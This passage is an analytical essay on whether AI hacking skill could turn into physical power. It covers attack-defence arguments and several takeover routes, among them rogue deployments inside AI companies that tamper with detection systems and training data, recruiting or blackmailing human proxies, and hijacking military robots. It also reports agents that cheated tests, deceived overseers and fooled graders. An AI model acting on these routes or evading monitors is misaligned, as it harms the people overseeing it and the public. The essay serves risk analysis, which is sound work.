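An attacker who could keep up the pace in the bottom row would have turned a brief nuisance into a prolonged disruption. But W also depends on the defenders, who change passwords, close the way in and disconnect equipment after the first attack. Ukraine's grid companies ran some substations by hand for weeks, which was inefficient but put those controls out of the hackers' reach. A faster attacker would find the next flaw sooner, but still couldn't log in to disconnected equipment.

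Bahrami and colleagues go too far when they blame human limits for all the weaknesses of computer attacks. One weakness they list is that revealing a weapon lets the enemy disarm it, which would be just as true of an AI's weapons. They argue more convincingly that people undervalue these attacks because the effects are hard to measure. Officials call a six-hour blackout "disruption" and a wrecked substation "damage", even if the blackout costs more.

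AI removes a shortage of skilled people, but victims can still repair their systems and retaliate. Theft has mostly needed skill and patience, so cheap skilled labour should increase it a lot. An attacker who seized a power grid, though, would still have to keep out the owner's engineers.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The balance between attack and defence can refer to several things, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attackers do, and whether attacking is worthwhile. In a review, Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how AI might affect each. Lohn found no single answer and calls the individual assessments preliminary.

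The table lists six of the 18 arguments. The last column applies them to a misaligned AI acting on its own, and those judgements are not Lohn's.

| Said to favour | Argument | With an AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | There are more defenders than attackers | weaker, if the AI can run many copies |
| Defence | Attacks take time | weaker |
| Defence | Attackers risk escalation | mixed: an AI has no territory to bomb, but people can switch off its computers |
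| Defence | Defenders can recover | mostly unchanged |
| Attack | One success is enough | stronger, because attempts are cheap |
| Attack | Defenders must keep systems running reliably | unchanged, even if the defenders use AI |

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that more investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders fix everything they find before attackers can use it. The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is

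1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a way in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

Attackers do best at an intermediate stage, when they find many software flaws that defenders still miss. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, little is left to exploit. On this view, better AI could be dangerous for a few years and then make software safer than it has ever been.

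The assumption about fixing is weak because organisations can be slow to install fixes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel's developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes, and some hospital and factory equipment runs for decades without updates. Attackers can use each published fix against anyone who hasn't yet installed it.

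Another reason attackers may gain more from AI, according to the NCSC's Dave Chismon, is that they can tell whether an exploit worked, while defenders often can't tell whether a precaution helped, as Martin reported in September. Clearer feedback may also make it easier for developers to train AI to attack well than to defend well. In addition, a person usually has to approve each defensive step in case it breaks something.

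In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, an outside author argued that if both sides have similar AI, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders, and operations that combine hacking with physical action. An AI that lacks physical skills would be badly placed to carry out such operations, though it could bribe an insider.

### The NCSC's warning in December 2026

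The NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Networks that don't meet the government's basic security standards are most at risk.

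The NCSC also warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time. It expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027, and wants organisations to install fixes for internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

This middle position has held up better than some earlier scepticism. In *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Tom Johansmeyer wrote that fear of AI hacking was repeating the exaggerated fear of cyber war, and that AI was unlikely to change the picture much. The comparison was fair, but models have since found serious flaws in widely used software and taken over a hardened test network, so the part about AI's skill now looks wrong. The older scepticism has held up better on whether attackers can turn that skill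 into lasting political gains.

### Where the comparison with human hackers breaks down

Past attackers had to choose between scale and adaptability. NotPetya could spread to thousands of machines in minutes, but it could only follow the instructions its makers had written. Human teams could adapt to each victim, but they had to sleep and took years to train. An AI that copies itself could spread widely and still adapt to each victim. In Palisade's test, a model already spread from country to country by copying itself, although the researchers had prepared the targets.

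Computing power still limits how many copies of itself an AI could run. Even if 50 agents the size of Kimi K3 could share 24 GPUs, a million agents would need about 480,000 GPUs, which would cost $11 billion to $17 billion a year to rent. All the money stolen from Bybit would cover five to seven weeks of rent. Smaller models would be cheaper to run, and an AI running secretly inside a large developer might not have to rent GPUs at all.

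Modern societies also depend on software far more than Iran's centrifuge plant or Ukraine's grid did. Ukraine's engineers could restore power by hand because the old manual switches still worked and they knew how to use them. A country that has removed its manual controls, or left its repairs to AI systems an attacker can also reach, might take much longer to recover.

Human attackers have also held back. A government that caused a month-long blackout in a nuclear-armed country would risk war, and criminals who attract too much attention lose their servers, as Colonial's attackers did. So the absence of a catastrophic attack is partly evidence of caution. A misaligned AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway would have less to lose. But it would also lack some of the protections human hackers have had. North Korea's thieves live in a country that won't extradite them, while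 an AI's copies run on machines that other people can unplug.

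## Arguments about getting from computers to physical force

The fourth premise of the objection from code is that a foothold in computers leads to hard power. Nobody has tested this by experiment, so the case for it rests mostly on scenarios, each only as plausible as its least plausible step. People who study takeover have worked out at least four scenarios. An AI might take over the company that made it, do the research that makes robots useful, get people to act for it, or hack an army's robots.

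In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, distinguishes between an AI escaping its developer's control and gaining hard power over the world. He argues that even if a company were as reckless as possible and its AI escaped easily, the AI would still have to outcompete humanity to gain that power.

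Greenblatt also roughly estimated the risk when a developer takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AIs that make AI research three times as fast pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% if they make research ten times as fast, and to 25% if they can do all of it themselves. He calls these estimates very uncertain. They depend on how much AI speeds up research, not directly on its hacking skill.

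### Taking over an AI company

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks a takeover is most likely to start inside an AI company. In her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she describes a chain of events that runs roughly like this:

1. Agents start a rogue deployment on the company's own computers.
2. They interfere with the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. The company keeps training better models. The agents recruit each new model, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them.
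4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect runs the company and decides what it trains next.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's models.
6. The group uses that dependence to seize hard power.

Agents might take the first step just to pass a test. If they couldn't pass honestly and had enough access, they could start unmonitored copies of themselves solely to find new ways of cheating, and those copies might keep running after the test. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that agents might set up an unauthorised deployment within an AI developer, for instance by planting malware in the systems it uses to build models.

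A rogue deployment inside a company has advantages over one outside. It doesn't have to rent or steal GPUs, and it is close to each new model as soon as the company trains it. A few thousand hidden agents might also be hard to spot among all those doing authorised work. The company would probably use AI analysts to look for them, but the hidden agents could tamper with the analysts. Cotra points out that AI analysts already make so many careless mistakes that a strange omission might not make anyone suspect sabotage.

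Cotra said that a hidden, lasting rogue deployment might already be possible, and that it was quite likely to become possible within six months unless security improved dramatically. She was forecasting only that agents would be able to take this first step toward a takeover, though some readers thought she meant a takeover within six months. She first gave the estimate in late August 2026, so the six months end in late February 2027. Even then the forecast will be hard to check, because a successful hidden deployment would go undetected.

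Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than 50% of the way to full-blown takeover. She was thinking mainly of how far the agents were willing to go: how many joined in, how well they cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. By that measure the attack was a big jump, but the agents had reached at most the first steps of the chain above. AI can't use a route to power until it has every skill that route requires.

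In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, posted before METR published its findings, a reader made a similar objection. The reader accepted that the attack showed extreme pursuit of a goal during one test, and that the path from there to lasting power-seeking and takeover was a coherent threat model, but said the attack had not established any of the later steps. This still seems right, because METR's investigation added a lot of evidence about cooperation and cheating but little about any wish for lasting power.

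Hacking, concealment and skill at AI research might get a hidden group through the first four steps of the chain. The fifth step, where the chain leaves the company, is the weakest because it depends on governments deciding to rely on AI for their defence. Cotra expects competition to push them to do so, because a country without AI generals and drone armies would fall behind. Even if she is right, the hidden group has to wait until they do. Patel gives a very broad range for when robots will be widespread, mentioning the later 2030s and the 2040s.

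A long wait would give people more time to discover the group. Cotra accepts this but doubts that it would be decisive, since each new model could help hide and expand the deployment. That depends on the new models joining. If even one refused and told an employee, the company could start looking for the deployment. At least one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did refuse to take part.

### Automated research, then robots

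Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, is the best-known advocate of a route through robots. He co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario based on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. In the ending where AI takes over, the US government deploys an AI throughout its armed forces and among its policymakers because it fears losing a race with China. The AI gains so much influence over the government that the government is very unlikely to shut it down. The United States then uses the AI to industrialise quickly and build robots, and a bioweapon follows only after that.

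Kokotajlo explained how the robots could come so quickly in a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*:

1. AIs automate coding and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
2. The company that owns it buys car factories, or forms partnerships with them, and converts them to make robots. Cars and robots need similar parts and materials.
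3. The company also pays millions of people to build things. Many have no training, so an AI watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes.
4. Superintelligences in a data centre steer the robots as they weld and assemble. The robots build more factories, which make more robots.

AI research is largely programming, so an AI that programs well can help build a better AI, which can then learn physical work. This route hardly needs hacking, and early hacking skill might even hinder it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors expects AI to master hacking before bioweapons. Governments would then face hard questions about AI security early, and might have some regulation in place before AI mastered the more dangerous skill.

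Forecasts for the first step, automated coding, have changed. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. He counts coding as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

Cotra also expects AI to automate research before it automates production. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in automating any kind of work. AI is "adequate" when it could make some progress without humans, even if very slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. She thinks AI will become adequate at AI research in the next couple of years, if it hasn't already, reach parity about two years later, and reach supremacy within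 another year.

Production here means everything it takes to make and run AI, including chip factories, power plants and mines. Cotra thinks that once AI has mastered research, production will mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Critics of this route object most to the claim that these two steps are most of what production will require.

How long the building takes depends largely on how fast robot production doubles. Suppose makers produce 80,000 humanoid robots a year and need to reach 100 million. That is a 1,250-fold increase, or 10.3 doublings.

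| Production doubles every | Time to reach 100 million robots a year |
|---|---|
| year | 10 years |
| six months | 5 years |
| three weeks | 7 months |

Counterpoint's shipment count roughly doubled every six months in the year to June 2026. Kokotajlo says doubling every few weeks should be possible in principle, because grass grows that fast on sunlight and a little water. He expects slower growth at first, with superintelligence running an industrial build-up about five times as fast as the American one in the Second World War.

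In an online discussion of a later scenario of this kind, one commenter asked whether shortages of electricity, grid connections and chip factories would hold back growth for years. A defender of the scenario replied that these bottlenecks are real but not tight enough to prevent the predicted growth, and that a company close to automating all AI research is probably also close to having robots that can build power plants. Someone who had spent a lot of time at industrial sites disagreed, saying that researchers dismiss practical problems. They said that even a basic-sounding task like folding sheet metal is very hard for machine learning. Permits, raw materials and transport also take years, they argued, and a project can't skip them the way a programmer can leave out a feature. They gave the example of SpaceX, which is older than Facebook but took far longer to mature.

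The evidence from 2026 gives each side some support. General models controlled simulated robots well without any robot training, but they seldom finished whole tasks with real robot arms, and nobody has tested whether AI can manage a supply chain. Going from brilliant research to competent industrial production is still the weakest step on this route. It is also the step for which today's evidence would be least useful if superintelligence arrived.

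### People who act for an AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence or a body to defeat humanity. In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks a large population of AIs would be just as worrying.

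His estimate of that population starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. One reader objected that a developer might spend all its money on training and have none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer who could raise the money for a risky training run could raise as much again once the run had succeeded.

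An estimate of 300 million agents looks high by the standards of 2026. If 50 agents of Kimi K3's size could share 24 H100s, that many would need 144 million H100s, which would cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion a year to rent. A smaller population could still be dangerous, but Karnofsky's comparison with the world's workforce depends on a population this large.

The AIs would still run on machines that people can switch off, so they would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely keep servers and build things. He suggests this sequence:

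1. The AIs recruit people through deception, blackmail, payment or a promise of better treatment after the takeover.
2. Those people rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the headquarters officially belongs to humans.
3. The AIs earn money there, buy more computing power, recruit more people and start making robots or weapons.
4. The headquarters becomes dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.
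5. AIs elsewhere join in, including many that people were counting on for help.

Karnofsky also considers a world that has deliberately kept its number of AIs small. A single AI there could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and start earning money. From outside, this might look like some people renting computers to trade shares. Hacking matters more here than in his other scenario because the AI has to find its own computers.

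Readers raised several objections. One was that AIs with even slightly different goals might not cooperate. Karnofsky answered that AIs from similar training would probably resemble one another more than they resemble people, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents did cooperate in July 2026. Another reader thought that warning signs would unite people, because nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas a civil war divides a population. That reader did not press the point, given humanity's record on global problems.

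According to a longer critique, so many desk workers might be of limited use, because research becomes valuable only after somebody has built prototypes, tested them and got a regulator's approval, and much of that depends on slow physical work. The critique also offers an easier way for an AI to get a headquarters. If rival countries come to see AI as a matter of survival, they may move their research to fortified sites with independent power supplies, and an AI working there would already be inside a potential headquarters.

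There is little evidence on how well an AI can get people to do things. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code, and AI advice made little difference to the novices in the biology trial. The builders Kokotajlo describes, who are coached by phone, would need much better help than those novices got, although an AI that could pay well could hire people who already knew the work.

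Getting helpers is probably the easy part, since people already do a lot of work for clients they have never met. Karnofsky's route is weakest between the second and fourth steps, when the site is large enough to attract attention but not yet strong enough to resist a police raid. Helpers who don't know they work for an AI can't report it, but they also have no reason to defend it.

### Hacking an army's robots

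If armies replace soldiers with machines, an attacker could get physical force by hacking alone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mostly worried about human coup leaders, such as a president or the head of an AI company. The steps would be similar for a misaligned AI:

1. Armed forces deploy large numbers of robots and drones that can fight without human operators.
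2. The attacker becomes far better at hacking than anyone defending those machines.
3. It finds flaws in many types of machine and attacks them at the same moment.
4. It disables some machines and uses the rest to seize the government.

The attacker wouldn't need the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

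They also argue that hacking many systems at once may be easier than it sounds. If AIs from a single company design most of an army's machines in a hurry, the machines may share software and therefore flaws. Suppose a coup needs control of at least eight of ten types of robot, and the attacker has a 50% chance of hacking each type. The coup succeeds about 5% of the time if the designs are independent, but half the time if one flaw affects them all.

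That is why Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers. It also recommends using the best hacking AI to find and fix flaws in critical systems before an attacker can exploit them.

The argument's obvious weakness is its first step, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves say that military systems in 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. However well it hacks, a misaligned AI can't change that unless it already has influence over what armies buy.

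The second step has also become less convincing. In 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's hacking results within weeks, and open-weight models followed months later. An attacker whose rivals are this close behind has only a short time in which it can find flaws that they can't. Forethought answers that fewer companies may compete as training costs rise, and that a company whose AIs do its research could pull far ahead.

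The report describes another scenario that needs no robots. An army relies on one AI system for advice, and plotters with exclusive hacking tools break into it. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by creating this impression, because soldiers who believe it don't resist. But soldiers can also phone one another to check. Human plotters also have to step forward and give orders, and an AI would need a person to do that for it, at least until soldiers got used to taking orders from a machine.

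### Power plants, chips and supply chains

On any route, an AI also has to overcome its dependence on infrastructure that people run. According to an online essay about how AI could kill everyone without nanotechnology, an AI can't survive even a short time without electricity, as people can. Until it has its own robots, it depends on human-run power stations and on a few data centres that governments could bomb, sabotage or disconnect. If it builds robots openly, other countries may attack before it has enough of them.

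In the essay's solution, the AI first takes over one country and rules through human puppets while it builds robots in secret. The author guesses that this might take about a year and names chip factories as the main difficulty. Control of a nuclear-armed country would also discourage attack. But the robot economy would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, and the author admits that hiding it could be difficult.

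In another online debate about how much an AI would need, one person imagined that all humans suddenly died, leaving a single very intelligent AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and GPUs reportedly last for decades, so the AI could scavenge parts from houses and data centres to build more robots and run more copies of itself. Eventually it could make its own chips with electron beams, a method that is simpler than the one chipmakers use today but far too slow for them.

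The other thought this ignored how quickly things would fail without people. Power grids would stop within days or a couple of weeks, and robots and factories would soon run short of parts that nobody was making. An AI could learn to manage without people, but it would need months or years of preparation first.

Both may be right about different AIs, since an AI spread over large data centres needs the grid and a tiny robot colony on solar power doesn't. The colony would grow slowly, though. Going from two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings, and if each took a year, the original solar panels would be two-thirds of the way through their lives by then. A participant in a related discussion also suspected that each robot made from salvaged parts would be less reliable than the one that built it.

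An AI that understood all this would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until it had replaced them. That protects people only if the AI understands its position and wants to survive. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist, so an AI can't be relied on to judge such questions well.

### When AI could do without people

Self-sufficient AI is AI that could keep its hardware, power and supply chains going without human help. Cotra proposed it as a milestone in January 2026 because people keep arguing over whether "artificial general intelligence" already exists. Her test, in Planned Obsolescence, is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought AIs might meet this test within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

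Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. The two debated their reasons in an exchange between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Much of the disagreement is over whether hardware or software is the main reason today's humanoid robots are of little use. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and the only limit would be how many there are.

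Lee thinks robots' bodies are bad too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals from cuts, while a robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He compares robots to planes, which beat birds in many ways, though nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Kokotajlo draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because planes became enormously useful without being able to repair themselves.

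In 2026, new general models rapidly improved the performance of real robot arms. This gives Cotra some support, because it suggests that better AI made the difference. But the trials were far too short to test Lee's main worries, which are wear and the cost of repairs.

Lee's other reason is experience. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. When Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

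That step matters here because today's AI depends on the work of so many people, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions. If the number were 30 million and machines did 99% of that work, AI would still need 300,000 people. Machines would have to do 99.99% of it to bring the number down to 3,000.

Cotra finds a figure in the thousands plausible, and thinks it would make the danger much greater because an AI might coerce or recruit that many people. Lee doesn't think a few thousand would be enough, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. He expects factories to keep using cheap specialised robots, with a human nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns, so he would take a boom in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

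They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answered that AI companies are already short of chips, so training AI to do these jobs would be lucrative, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is fairly convincing for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of ordinary companies that supply them, where automation may not be profitable and she relies on general-purpose robots that don't exist yet.

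Cotra also thinks superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. This disagreement explains part of the difference between their forecasts, and current evidence does little to settle it.

### Ruling people and replacing them

An AI that wanted to get rid of humanity would first have to be able to keep itself running without people, or it would soon stop working. It might not need that ability if it only wanted to be in charge. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical jobs.

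Human rulers routinely act through other people. Stalin ran the Soviet Union without personally arresting anyone or mining any coal. Police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, and most employees do what they are told without asking who ultimately decided it.

Even Lee, who is doubtful about robots, accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

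That is a serious objection, because a ruler who depends on people can lose their support. Forethought's report points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has always limited what rulers can do. Forethought worries that AI could remove that limit for a human ruler. But an AI ruling through people would still face it, since soldiers could desert and the engineers at a power station could turn the AI off.

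The table shows what each route requires of an AI that wants to rule. An AI that wants to replace people needs physical competence on all four routes.

| Route | Physical competence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of an AI company | postponed | people build the automated armies and industries that the AI later controls |
| Automated research, then robots | still required | the AI needs working robots and factories before it can act against people |
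| People who act for an AI | avoided | people do the physical work for as long as they obey |
| Hacking an army's robots | still required | the robots must already be able to fight, though the army and its suppliers do the work of building them |

The route through people is the only one that could open before robots work well, so it matters most to the objection from code. But after the early stages, hacking helps less on this route than on the others. An AI can hire people with stolen money and blackmail them with stolen secrets, but neither makes a whole country obey for years. An AI that relied on people also couldn't credibly threaten to kill everyone, because they would know it needed them to keep the power on. It could still threaten particular people or cities, as human dictators do, if enough others were willing to carry out the threats.
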